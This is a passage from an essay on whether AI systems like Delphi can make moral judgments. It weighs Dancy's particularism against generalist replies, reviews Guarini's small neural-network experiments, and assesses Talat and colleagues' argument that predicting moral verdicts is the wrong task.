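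Using a program to paraphrase and divide scenarios comes closer to a general repair than retraining on particular phrases, because the program can also process scenarios that nobody has complained about. It also makes the reasons for an answer easier to inspect. A developer can see which judgments the program dropped and change a rule that causes trouble.

The measured gain was modest. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult, morally charged queries from the demo and fell by 2.0% on a sample of the Norm Bank. If both figures are percentage points, the hybrid gives more correct answers overall only when more than about 35% of queries are difficult ones. A defender could fairly reply that accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even though approving of genocide is a much worse mistake than misjudging a quarrel between roommates.

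### Whether a patch reaches new phrases

One objection is that each patch covers only the phrases people have already found, and the next visitor can type something else. Delphi+ learned from what visitors had typed into the demo, and the difficult test for Delphi-Hybrid came from the same source. The demo's early updates give the objection some support. The odd verdict on mashed potatoes described in Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* was gone by version 1.0.4, but Fraser and colleagues still got contradictory answers about religious tradition from that version.

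Supporters of better training reply that, unlike a list of exceptions, a trained model can apply what it learned from one corrected example to similar ones. Broader training should let it apply the correction to a wider range of cases. An experiment on hate speech by Jiang and colleagues provides evidence for this, although they ran it for another reason.

The researchers used Dynahate, a collection of posts that annotators built in four rounds of increasing difficulty. In the first round, annotators wrote posts meant to fool a hate-speech detector. In the second, they edited those posts. In the third, they adapted hateful material from the internet, and in the fourth, they concentrated on particular groups of people. The researchers trained three models on 100 posts from the first round and tested them on all four. They also trained a version of Delphi on 100 posts from every round. The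 scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missed hate speech and false alarms.

| Model and training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, round 1 only | 86.7 | 62.0 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| UNICORN, round 1 only | 86.9 | 67.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| Delphi, round 1 only | 86.3 | 71.1 | 66.3 | 65.1 |
| Delphi, all rounds | 88.8 | 81.2 | 79.8 | 77.4 |

The three models did equally well on the round they had trained on, but Delphi did best on the others. The same 100 corrections generalized better in a model that had already learned from 1.7 million moral judgments. That counts against the strong form of the objection, that a patch fixes only the phrases it contains.

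Delphi lost between 15 and 21 points on the later rounds, and it recovered 10 to 13.5 of them only after training on posts from those rounds. The version trained on those posts had four times as many examples in total, which may explain some of the improvement. But its score on the first round rose by only 2.5 points, so most of the gain on the later rounds probably came from training on the new kinds of post.

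Detecting hate speech is a different task from judging acts, so a direct test on moral verdicts would be more convincing. Developers could retrain a model on corrected verdicts for grave acts with "if it creates jobs" added, then test it on the same acts with "if it makes everyone happy", which the new training data would leave out. They would also need to check that the model still approved of minor acts with either phrase, since it could pass the first test by condemning everything. The 2025 article reports no such test.

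Any such repair also needs correct labels to train towards. For the difficult queries from the demo, Jiang and colleagues asked five annotators and took the majority's answer as correct. The five disagreed on some queries, which the researchers reported separately as ambiguous. If the annotators split three to two on one of these queries, a model that gives the minority's answer is marked wrong, and further training would push it towards the majority's answer.

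## The particularist objection to judging from a short text

Some philosophers would object that the five annotators had too little information to judge the acts, even if they had all agreed on every difficult query. They read a short text about an act and usually didn't learn who did it, to whom, or what had happened before.

The most developed form of this objection draws on moral particularism, which the philosopher Jonathan Dancy defended in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). Dancy was writing about human judges, long before Delphi.

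Particularism is the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on general moral principles. Generalists hold that it does, though the principles may be complex. Dancy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, distinguishes two kinds of principle. An absolute principle makes every act of a certain type wrong overall, whatever else is true of it. A contributory principle makes a feature count against every act that has it, though other features may outweigh it. If "don't break promises" is only contributory, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but the act may still be right. Dancy thinks that moral judgment needs neither kind.

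### The borrowed book

Dancy's argument rests on the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. In one example from *Moral Reasons*, Ann borrows a book from Ben, which would normally give her a reason to return it to him, but then finds out that he stole it from the library. On Dancy's view, Ann now has no reason at all to give the book back to Ben. Selim Berker summarises the case in a seminar handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013).

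Dancy claims that the borrowing no longer gives Ann any reason to return the book to Ben. A generalist could easily accept the weaker claim that it gives her as much reason as ever, but that she has a stronger reason to take the book to the library. Dancy also thinks that the same feature can count in favour of one act and against a different one. In another of his examples, a boy squashes worms for fun. Pleasure usually counts in favour of doing something, but here the boy's pleasure makes the act worse.

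Dancy therefore separates the reasons in a case from the facts that affect whether, and how strongly, they count.

| Role | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Favourer | Is a reason for the act | She is in trouble and needs my help |
| Disfavourer | Is a reason against the act | The remark would hurt him |
| Enabler | Allows another fact to be a reason | I made the promise freely |
| Disabler | Stops another fact from being a reason | The lender stole the book |
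| Intensifier | Makes a reason stronger | I am the only other person around |
| Attenuator | Makes a reason weaker | Somebody else is already helping her |

A qualifying phrase can play any of these roles. In "killing a bear to save a child", saving the child is a favourer. Living in the middle of nowhere disables the usual reason against mowing the lawn late at night, that the noise wakes people, but it is not itself a reason to mow then. The difference matters when an act has a second fault. Having no neighbours nearby does not excuse mowing with a stolen mower, whereas saving a child might excuse even a serious theft. Fixed scores added into a single total could not represent this difference.

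In his later work, Dancy relied less on such examples and more on a comparison with other kinds of reason. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy finds it incredible that moral reasons should follow a different logic, especially since nobody has found a reliable way to tell moral reasons from the rest. In a handout, Berker disputes the starting point. Some epistemologists would say that the red appearance is still a reason to believe the thing is red, but that knowing about the drug outweighs it. Others would say that Dancy has described only part of the reason.

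### The objection in four steps

Applied to verdict systems, Dancy's ideas give the following argument.

1. What a feature of an act counts for depends on the other features of the case.
2. No finite list, drawn up in advance, names every feature that may matter.
3. A short scenario leaves out most of the features that may matter.
4. So a verdict on a short scenario judges a type of act and not a particular case.

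Step 1 assumes only holism. Step 3 is mostly an observation about short texts. For example, "Ignoring a phone call from my friend" fits both someone who is driving and someone who knows that the friend is in danger.

Step 2, the claim that no finite list is enough, requires full particularism, something like Dancy's earlier position that there are no substantial, finite moral principles without exceptions. Holism alone is too weak to support this step, because a feature's effect could depend on other features even if there were only forty of them to check.

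Dancy's encyclopedia entry gives step 2 less support than one might expect. He imagines a generalist who repairs a principle each time somebody finds an exception. Having promised is a reason to act, unless the promised act is immoral, somebody forced the promise, and so on. Dancy sees no obvious stopping point, but he allows that critics may eventually run out of exceptions. He objects that even then, the long formula would guarantee that there is a reason somewhere inside it without being a reason itself, because it includes enablers. That nobody forced Ann to promise, for example, is an enabler and doesn't itself count in favour of keeping the promise. This may be right, but it leaves open whether the list ends. Berker finds it difficult to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of Dancy's cases.

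The conclusion in step 4 does not depend on step 2. Even if only four further facts could affect whether Ann should return the book, "returning a book to the person who lent it" includes none of them. Step 2 supports a stronger conclusion, that no questionnaire written in advance could be guaranteed to collect every relevant fact.

Any text describes a type of case rather than a particular case. Even a few paragraphs about a phone call would fit many possible calls, and extra detail would only narrow the type. A verdict on the type is good enough when every case that fits the description deserves the same verdict. For example, hardly any added detail would make "torturing babies just for fun" acceptable.

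Particularism does not excuse Delphi's approval of genocide that creates jobs, because no missing circumstance would make that verdict right. Dancy can agree, since his later view allows that some reasons may never vary, as long as this is due to their specific content and not to the nature of reasons in general. He also accepts, as his opponents do, that two cases can deserve different verdicts only if they differ in some relevant way. The particularist objection concerns the limits of judging from a short text, which would remain even if training removed all of Delphi's flips in verdict.

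### Whether anyone can know the relevant context beforehand

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, make a claim close to step 2 without relying on particularism. In a passage on ethical judgments "in a vacuum", they note that Delphi's only context is the text snippet. Many snippets have no subject or only a general "you", as in "stealing money if you are bored", so they apply to any moral agent. This supports the conclusion that Delphi judges types of act. Talat and colleagues add that it is unclear which forms of context a particular moral decision requires, and that it may be impossible to determine this beforehand.

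Their claim is about what people can know, which makes it weaker than step 2. A complete list might exist even if nobody could write it before meeting the case. The weaker claim still causes trouble for a developer, because someone who doesn't know which facts matter can't check whether the scenarios include them. Talat and colleagues therefore suspect that missing context biases the sample of situations a model trains on.

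Talat and colleagues support the passage with a 2016 experiment by Francis and colleagues, in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently when they read them as text than when they acted them out in virtual reality. The experiment shows that presentation affects people's choices, but it is weaker evidence that the text left out a morally relevant fact, because virtual reality may have presented the same facts more vividly or put people under more pressure. If pressure makes people choose badly, the text could be the better guide. The experiment therefore doesn't justify a stronger claim than the one Talat and colleagues made, which they qualified with "possibly".

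### Fixed principles for variable reasons

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two generalists, accept for the sake of argument that reasons vary with context but deny that particularism follows, because a fixed principle can specify when a feature counts. Their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), gives an example from Kant. On their reading, the fact that an act would make somebody happy counts in its favour when the happiness is consistent with Kant's basic moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise.

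The stolen book allows the same treatment. Let $b$ be 1 if Ann borrowed the book from Ben and 0 if she didn't, and let $e$ be 1 if Ben is entitled to have it and 0 if he isn't. Her reason $r$ to return the book to him could then be

$$r = b \times e$$

The borrowing makes a difference when $e$ is 1 but not when $e$ is 0, as holism requires. Yet the formula is short and has no exceptions in these two cases.

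Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness is just pleasure without malice, it is no accident that a boy's malicious pleasure in squashing worms isn't good.

McKeever and Ridge also argue directly for the kind of list that step 2 rules out. People with practical wisdom judge well in a great range of new situations. McKeever and Ridge say this is possible only if a finite number of considerations can be reasons, and a finite number of enablers and defeaters affect them in regular ways. Critics reply that the argument overestimates wise people, who might judge reliably across a wide range of situations and still fail in a completely new one. That reply also helps the developers of verdict systems, who could reasonably settle for the same kind of reliability.

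McKeever and Ridge make step 2 look doubtful, but they don't show that a short scenario contains enough information for a verdict. Their kind of principle needs a value for $e$, and "returning a book to the person who lent it" doesn't supply one. Even a system that had learned the principle perfectly would have to assume that lenders usually own their books, which is sensible but gives the wrong answer in Ann's case.

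Another generalist reply avoids holism by including more of the facts in the reason. On this view, Ann's whole reason is that she borrowed the book from Ben and that he rightfully owned it, and that reason always counts. This reply may well succeed against Dancy, but it also implies that a sentence about borrowing states only part of the reason, so the problem with short scenarios remains.

### Ross and general claims about types of act

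The British philosopher W. D. Ross offers a better defence of judging types. In 1930 he proposed a set of prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, acting justly and not causing harm. Each always counts for something, though another may outweigh it. Ross saw little use in looking for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. If a system answers "breaking a promise" with "it's wrong", his followers could therefore read the verdict as the claim that promise-breaking counts against an act. Facts missing from the scenario affect only the overall balance, so they can't make that claim false.

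Ross's followers already agree that a short scenario can't settle what to do overall, since a missing fact might outweigh the stated ones. Chappell (2005), in *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's book, insists that particularism has to be more than the platitude that circumstances alter cases. Holism matters most here because it adds that a missing fact may also cancel the contributory claim. If Dancy is right, "borrowing a book gives you a reason to return it to the lender" isn't even partly true of Ann.

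Dancy tries to show that Ross's duties vary from case to case too. If someone has promised not to keep their next three promises, keeping the next one would break that earlier promise. Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow is considerate, but Dancy sees nothing in its favour. A follower of Ross could reply that the torturer's comfort counts very slightly in its favour.

Dancy also asks how Ross could learn from one case that a feature counts the same way in every case. The usual answer is to isolate the feature and ask whether it would decide the issue if it were the only relevant one. Dancy objects that every feature passes this test, because the test already assumes the feature is relevant. He compares the method to measuring a footballer's contribution by imagining the match with no other players on the field. Asking a verdict system about "breaking a promise" with no further details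 seems similar.

When people read a bare scenario, though, they usually assume ordinary circumstances, and several philosophers have tried to say what general moral claims mean on that assumption. Mark Lance and Margaret Little treat "lying is wrong" as true under normal or privileged conditions, which may be absent in a game where deception is part of the fun. Richard Holton adds an unstated clause, so that an act is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it". Even Dancy allows that pain may be bad by default, so that only the exceptions need explaining. According to Smith's *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* (2006), Dancy's *Moral Reasons* also lets a principle serve as a "reminder" of the importance a property can have.

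Holton reads Delphi's verdict "it's wrong" on "killing a bear" as meaning that killing a bear is wrong if "that's it", with nothing more to the case. This fits the view of Jiang and colleagues that moral judgments are defeasible, and it gives short verdicts a legitimate use. But people who type in their own situations may leave out an unusual detail because they don't realise that it matters. The "that's it" condition is then false, and Delphi's output doesn't show that the verdict depended on it.

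### Whether a learned pattern would satisfy a particularist

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against particularism from the way people learn moral words. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, often in agreement with one another. If right acts had nothing in common that non-moral terms could describe, learners would have nothing to pick up from the examples, and their agreement about new cases would be unexplained. The three conclude that a pattern must connect non-moral features to rightness, which is close to what generalists mean by a principle.

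Delphi's accuracy on unseen examples may not support this argument. It shows that the Norm Bank contains patterns a model can learn, but these are patterns in how crowdworkers judge short descriptions. Crowdworkers may agree partly because short descriptions leave out unusual circumstances, so everyone assumes the usual ones. Their judgments could be quite regular even if the right verdicts on full cases were not.

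Dancy answered Jackson, Pettit and Smith's 2000 paper in 1999, the year before it came out. He suggested that artificial neural networks might show how somebody could learn right from wrong without principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini points out that such networks do follow rules, including the training algorithm, but not moral ones.

Dancy's account of moral experience sounds a little like a description of a trained network. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares understanding cruelty with understanding the word "and". English speakers understand "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without tracing both back to a core meaning, because they have learned a range of things that "and" can do in a sentence. Similarly, an experienced judge has learned a range of differences that cruelty can make, and can recognise a new one. Delphi's verdicts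 on ignoring a phone call showed some of the same flexibility.

A generalist might reply that the trained network is itself a very long principle, since it has a finite number of parameters and they determine its output. But generalists and particularists already agree not to count a similarly long list as a principle. Both usually accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way, so in theory somebody could list every combination of non-moral facts with its verdict. Thirty yes-or-no facts would give more than a billion combinations. Neither side calls such a list a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* relies on the idea of a "surveyable" standard, one of limited length and complexity. Delphi plainly has too many parameters to survey, though a shorter principle might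 still describe what they do.

A particularist could accept how Delphi learned but still object to the short texts it had to judge. For Dancy, the main task is to work out what matters in a situation. In a verdict system, the person who writes the scenario has already done much of this by choosing which few facts to mention. On Dancy's account, a judge can also defend a verdict by describing a simpler case where the same feature has a clearer effect, which Delphi cannot do.

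### Guarini's experiments with small networks

Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, tested Dancy's suggestion by building a neural network that sorted moral cases. He trained it on 22 very short cases, most of which came in two forms, with Jack and Jill swapped. For example, "Jack kills Jill; innocent lives are saved" was permissible, while "Jack kills Jill; Jack makes lots of money" was not. He then tested the network on 38 more cases. Wallach (2007) describes the experiment in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*.

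The network was relatively good at sorting the new cases, though Wallach gives no score. It was also sensitive to the choice of training cases. If they didn't show Jack and Jill doing exactly the same permissible and impermissible things, the network could become biased towards men or women. Delphi's designers faced a similar problem on a much larger scale.

Guarini concluded that a network might classify nontrivial cases without principles, but that reclassification was "more problematic". Reclassifying means changing a verdict on reflection, often after comparing one case with another. Someone who has judged two similar cases differently can revise one verdict or look for a relevant difference, but the network could do neither. Wallach reports that the network couldn't derive a principle or give a rationale for its answers, and that Guarini thought more developed artificial moral agents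 would need this ability.

In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) examined the inner workings of a later network. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases add a motive or a consequence, drawn from six possible motives and eight possible consequences. The network takes in one phrase at a time and keeps a copy of its previous internal state so it can combine each phrase with the earlier ones. The target output is 1 for a permissible case and −1 for an impermissible one. Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing.

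He compared two ways of training the network. One required a verdict only at the end of a case. The other also required a classification at each stage as the phrases came in, so the target could change when a new phrase supplied a motive. Networks trained at each stage always learned faster, and some learned only that way. At least in this small setting, practice in giving provisional verdicts made the final ones easier to learn.

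Guarini then studied a pair of cases based on an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Thomson imagines that someone kidnaps you and connects you to a violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. She compares walking away from him with abortion after rape, and some people who first judged the two differently have changed their minds. Guarini trained his network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, but killing for the same purpose as impermissible.

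One case had Jill kill Jack to escape such a burden, which also spared her nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy. The network classified it as impermissible. Guarini then measured how close the network's internal representation of this case was to each of the two groups, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top} S^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the position of the case, $\mu$ is the average position of a group, and $S$ measures how widely the group spreads in each direction. In one dimension, a case 3 units from the average of a group with a standard deviation of 3 has a distance of 1. A case 2 units from the average of a group with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a distance of 4.

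By this measure, Jill's case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. In Guarini's explanation, her freedom and privacy still pulled the case towards permissibility, although killing outweighed them in the final verdict. The permissible group may also have been more spread out, which would make any case count as closer to it.

If Guarini's explanation is right, the network resembles Ross's theory more than Dancy's. An outweighed consideration still counts for something, whereas Ann's borrowing of the stolen book is supposed to count for nothing. Guarini therefore argues that contributory principles describe the network better than holism does. He lets a contribution's strength vary from case to case but keeps its direction fixed.

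This weakens Dancy's appeal to neural networks, but it provides little evidence about morality itself. Guarini chose both the labels and the vocabulary, which had only 14 motives and consequences, so the experiment couldn't test whether the list of morally relevant features is finite. A network trained on cases like the stolen book might also arrange its cases differently.

The distances suggest how reclassification might begin. A case classified on one side but closer to the other group may be one that a person could come to see differently. Guarini proposes that a separate, more reflective process could use this information, because the classifier alone can't produce reasons, either for its own use or for other people.

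## The case that verdict prediction is the wrong task

Talat and colleagues object to the task of predicting moral judgments from text, and so to any model trained for it, whereas much of the public criticism of Delphi concerned particular outputs. They think a classifier that sorts moral cases correctly but can't give reasons does different work from a judge, rather than half of the same work.

Only some of the arguments against verdict prediction depend on Delphi's mistakes. To separate them from the rest, we can imagine a perfected Delphi that always returns the judgment its annotators would most often give and never changes it because of an irrelevant phrase. If an argument also applies to this system, the verdict changes that visitors found in the real Delphi are not evidence for it.

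### What a perfect predictor would reproduce

Talat and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a model predicts unseen judgments well. They reply that, at best, it gives the same spread of answers as a poll of the people whose judgments it learned from. It can only mimic those people as they were when the data was collected. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the first version of the paper, Talat, Blix and colleagues add that nobody could reasonably expect such a model to learn a general sense of ethics, even if its name suggests an oracle.

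This argument applies fully to the perfected Delphi. If its annotators came from a slaveholding society, it would label slavery acceptable however anyone worded the question. It might even do more harm than the real Delphi, because the real one's verdicts changed with the wording, which at least gave people a reason not to trust it. Talat and colleagues mention nineteenth-century justifications of slavery and twentieth-century homophobia, and they expect later generations to view some present judgments the same way.

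The annotators' judgments weren't all moral, either. Delphi returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is a health matter. It returned "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee both "if you're Mormon" and "if you're pregnant", although one answer presumably reflects a religious rule and the other medical advice. A Delphi that predicted the annotators' judgments perfectly would still mix moral, religious and medical ones. Better labels could separate them, though, so this is an objection to the Norm Bank rather than to prediction itself.

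Two other arguments in the paper do depend on prediction errors, so the problems they raise would shrink as predictions improved. The first is that good predictions require training scenarios that represent the situations people will ask about, and Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone knows what a representative sample would look like. Delphi's approval of genocide that creates jobs is good evidence for this doubt, since hardly any contributor would have written such a scenario. The second is that short texts are often ambiguous. In one of Delphi's own examples, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has.

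Jiang and colleagues could accept the argument about perfect prediction and still say that measuring opinion is useful. They call Delphi a "neural snapshot" of its training data that researchers can use to study present perceptions of morality. Talat and colleagues allow this use but want its supporters to compare the results with surveys, fieldwork and behavioural experiments, as they would for any other new instrument.

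Brittleness is most damaging to the defence that Delphi only describes what crowdworkers think. Nobody thinks that American crowdworkers approve of genocide when it creates jobs, so Delphi's verdict is a false measurement of their views. The defence would be stronger if rewording changed fewer verdicts, but that would not affect the argument that even perfect prediction is the wrong task.

Whether a predicted verdict works as advice depends on the question. Delphi called greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. It also called it "okay" in Qatar, which Jiang and colleagues count as an error. A traveller who wants to avoid offence needs to know what people there think, so an accurate report is almost a complete answer. Whether slavery is wrong doesn't depend on local opinion in this way. The Norm Bank leans towards roommates, in-laws and weddings,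 so much of it may concern etiquette, where prediction is least objectionable. Delphi's output doesn't indicate whether a question is about etiquette or morality.

### Whether a verdict can be only a report

Talat and colleagues also deny that a system can issue moral verdicts and remain descriptive. A moral judgment ranks some acts or states of the world above others, so in their view providing one is normative "regardless of context", whatever the builders intend. They add that Jiang and colleagues described the Norm Bank as a moral textbook for machines, and that a descriptive model would not need one.

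Saying "it's wrong" condemns an act unless something in the context shows that the speaker is only reporting an opinion. An interpreter who translates "stealing is fine," for example, isn't recommending theft, because everyone in the room knows whose opinion it is. The claim that such words pass moral judgment "regardless of context" therefore seems too strong, but Delphi's website had little besides a notice to show that its verdicts were reports.

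Jiang and colleagues answer that they mean Delphi's outputs as reports, such as "people think abandoning babies is bad". They compare Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has asked thousands of people about their moral views since 1981 and reports the most common answers by country or region. The survey's staff don't endorse the answers they publish, and nobody accuses them of trying to create norms.

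The comparison supports Jiang and colleagues' account of what they intended. But the survey presents its results as survey results and identifies the population, whereas Delphi printed only the judgment. A user who wants advice can take that judgment as advice without misreading the text. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) write in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* that language models already give personal moral advice to millions of people, though these are chat models, not Delphi.

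Even a clearly labelled report can influence people. Jiang and colleagues cite work by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, according to which people are more likely to say that others should avoid an act if they believe most people try to avoid it. Jiang and colleagues accept that systems like Delphi might become moral authorities, but they oppose that use and support regulation against it. However, a policy about how people use Delphi doesn't make its verdicts any less normative for someone who ignores the policy.

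Changing the output would help more. If Delphi had printed "70 of 100 American annotators called this wrong", few users would have mistaken the sentence for a ruling. Jiang and colleagues list such distributions of opinion among their open questions. Somebody would still have to decide whose opinions to count. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge relying on prescriptive standards when they tested Delphi. They treated the majority's answer as correct and used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which, they note, excludes the opinions of people who support slavery.

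### The ox and the jar of marbles

Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat the average of people's moral judgments as an estimate of the right answer. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the true weight. They argue that a moral question has no single answer that anyone can check, as they could check the ox's weight on a scale.

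The arithmetic of the ox shows what averaging requires. Write each guess as

$$g_i = w + b + e_i$$

where $w$ is the true weight, $b$ is an error that everybody shares, and $e_i$ is the guesser's own error. The average of $n$ guesses is then

$$\bar g = w + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

If the personal errors are independent and centred on zero, the last term shrinks as $n$ grows. For example, if a typical personal error is 50 kg, the average of 100 such errors is typically only 5 kg. But the shared error $b$ doesn't shrink. If everyone guesses 30 kg too low, the average is also 30 kg too low, however many people guess.

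Jiang and colleagues reply by comparing moral judgments to guesses at the number of marbles in a jar. One person's guess may be far off, but the average of many guesses comes closer. Someone who believes in objective moral truths could hope that many moral judgments converge on them in the same way, while someone who doesn't could treat the judgments as material from which people construct a morality. Jiang and colleagues don't choose between these views.

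The reply shows that the ox argument rests on a disputed premise, since a moral realist thinks that there is a $w$, but it doesn't deal with $b$. Talat and colleagues point out that in parts of Europe a majority holds anti-Roma views, and asking more people there would only measure the prejudice more precisely. A realist would need a reason to think that moral errors are mostly individual rather than shared, and the history of slavery suggests that they aren't. So the jar of marbles gives a user very little reason to treat the majority's verdict as advice on anything a whole society might have got wrong.

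Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), add a problem that would arise even if nobody were prejudiced. Different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, and the combined judgments can contradict one another even when each person's are consistent. In an invented example, three annotators agree that Ann acted wrongly only if she made a promise and had no excuse for breaking it.

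| | She promised | She had no excuse | She acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's row is inconsistent even though every annotator's row is consistent. The perfected Delphi would return the majority's row if someone asked it the three questions separately. This would look like one of Delphi's inconsistencies, but accurate prediction would cause it, and more training on the same judgments wouldn't remove it.

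Talat and colleagues also object that the Norm Bank's conflicting judgments are normal in a survey but useless as the basis of a normative system. Jiang and colleagues call this "philosophically mistaken", and they seem to be right on the general point. Moral philosophers routinely begin with conflicting intuitions, then revise both the intuitions and their principles until the two fit, a method known as reflective equilibrium. Scientists also start from inconsistent data. But Jiang and colleagues add that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies in the way these theories require. Their defence therefore supports using the Norm Bank as a starting point for a later theory, but not giving users Delphi's verdicts before anyone has done the revising.

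### Debate and accountability

Talat and colleagues see ethics as something people keep working out together by disagreeing. The abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of gay people happened because some people contested the majority view. To contest a verdict, people need to know which norms produced it and have someone to argue with. Delphi offered neither. Talat and colleagues call a normative model built from existing judgments "populism without democracy" because it appeals to majority opinion without giving anyone a chance to take part.

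Chat models have weakened part of this argument because they can give reasons and respond to objections. Talat and colleagues would probably answer that a language model doesn't mean anything by what it outputs, but that claim is much more contested. Also, winning an argument with a chat model usually changes only that conversation, so the next person to ask may well get the old answer.

Accountability is harder to supply. The crowdworkers who labelled the Norm Bank could, in principle, answer for their own judgments. Delphi recombined those judgments, without the workers' knowledge or control, into verdicts on cases none of the workers had seen, so its verdicts belonged to no particular person or company. In 2021, Talat and colleagues concluded that moral judgments have no inherent utility unless someone can hold the judge to account. The 2022 version of their paper adds that such judgments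 are dangerous because they close off debate.

The gap isn't inevitable, though, because a court or regulator can hold a company responsible for what it does with a model's verdicts. Talat and colleagues mention that European data protection law gives people some right to challenge automated decisions. Their argument is a good reason to name a responsible person before anyone acts on a verdict, but it gives less support to the view that nobody should ever compute one.

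Jiang and colleagues argue instead that people shouldn't consult Delphi at all. They write that it "should not be used" as an independent moral authority and propose it as a component of other AI systems. In one test, they used Delphi to steer a program that writes short stories. The stories scored 12.1% to 30.5% higher for prosocial content than those from the best alternatives, with no loss in writing quality. Delphi also helped the program avoid a plot in which a mother had been married to her own child for many years.

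The defence that a verdict is a component of a larger system rather than advice works well for a story generator, where nobody takes moral advice from the verdicts. It works less well for another use that Jiang and colleagues suggest, which is alerting a human to intervene when, for example, someone calls for violence. The person who receives the alert is then taking the verdict as advice. If the system acts without such a person, the people it affects may never learn that there was a verdict. Talat and colleagues worry about this because layers of software would leave users little room to challenge a moral prediction on principle.

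### "Unsafe at any accuracy"

Talat and colleagues call any such model "unsafe at any accuracy", echoing *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous design in American cars. In their view, a developer can't make a moral verdict system safe by making it more accurate.

Some critics of verdict prediction would rather have safety features that need no moral understanding. A seat belt prevents injuries without any grasp of ethics, and engineers could build similar limits into AI systems. The analogy suits hazards that engineers can specify in advance. It is less helpful for a hate-speech filter, which has to separate hateful posts from posts that quote or condemn them. Whoever draws that distinction makes a moral judgment, and the filter has to predict how it applies to new posts.

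The perfected Delphi shows which of the arguments the slogan covers.

| Argument | Does it apply to the perfected Delphi? | What do the flips add? |
|---|---|---|
| The training scenarios are unrepresentative | Much less | Strong evidence |
| Models misread ambiguous text | Much less | Some evidence |
| Short texts leave out context | Yes | Nothing |
| A predictor mimics one group at one time | Yes | Nothing |
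| Issuing a verdict is normative | Yes | Nothing |
| Averaging doesn't reveal what is right | Yes | Nothing |
| A model can't debate or answer for its verdicts | Yes | A little, since more wrong verdicts need challenging |

So anyone who cites "if it makes everyone happy" as proof that machines can't do ethics is using evidence that doesn't support most of the arguments on this list. A developer can just as easily make the reverse mistake of thinking that removing every flip answers the whole list, when it answers only the arguments about sampling and ambiguity.

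The word "unsafe" is still too strong for the surviving arguments. They show that a verdict has no authority of its own, but the harm it does depends on how people use it. Someone who asked the perfected Delphi about running a blender at 5am would come to no harm, while a hospital that let it allocate organs might do a great deal of harm. Talat and colleagues themselves say that people should judge a technology's safety in the context of its proposed application.

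### Scoring the reasons instead of the verdict

Snoswell and colleagues also want researchers to stop scoring models on verdict accuracy, but their conclusion is nearly the opposite of Talat and colleagues'. They expect people to use AI as a moral adviser and want its advice to be better. Of the 69 papers in their survey, all but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the model's judgments with a reference standard such as crowdworkers' answers. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning.

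Snoswell and colleagues take Talat and colleagues to object mainly that the crowdworkers were unrepresentative, and describe their own concern as more fundamental. They argue that, outside extreme cases, reasonable people can disagree about most complex moral questions, so there is no correct label to score against. (The ox argument doesn't depend on who the crowdworkers were either, so the two papers are closer on this point than Snoswell and colleagues suggest.) Instead of accuracy, they propose requiring models to be reasonable, as people in a pluralistic society require of one another. A reasonable agent's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, and it can justify them with adequate reasons. It treats morally similar cases consistently, and its mistakes are understandable.

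Brittleness counts against a system under this standard. Approving of genocide is outside any acceptable range, and treating "in secret" differently from "if others don't see it" is inconsistent. The perfected Delphi would be more consistent but would still fail because it gives no reasons. The standard is also fairer to a model that disagrees with the majority. But someone still has to set the acceptable range, and a committee setting it in 1850 might have included slavery.

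Snoswell and colleagues would also change what models have to judge. In nearly all the tests, a researcher has already reduced each case to the facts that matter. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work and grading the model on the rest. They would instead give the model the unfiltered information that an agent has, such as long recordings or logs of its own actions, and see whether it notices that the situation raises a moral question.

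Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, use an analogy from arithmetic to explain how predicting moral judgments differs from moral reasoning. Many people believe that division always makes a number smaller, although 8 divided by ½ is 16. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce this mistake, so it would not be good at mathematics. In their view, Delphi similarly models common moral intuitions but lacks the competence that moral reasoning needs.

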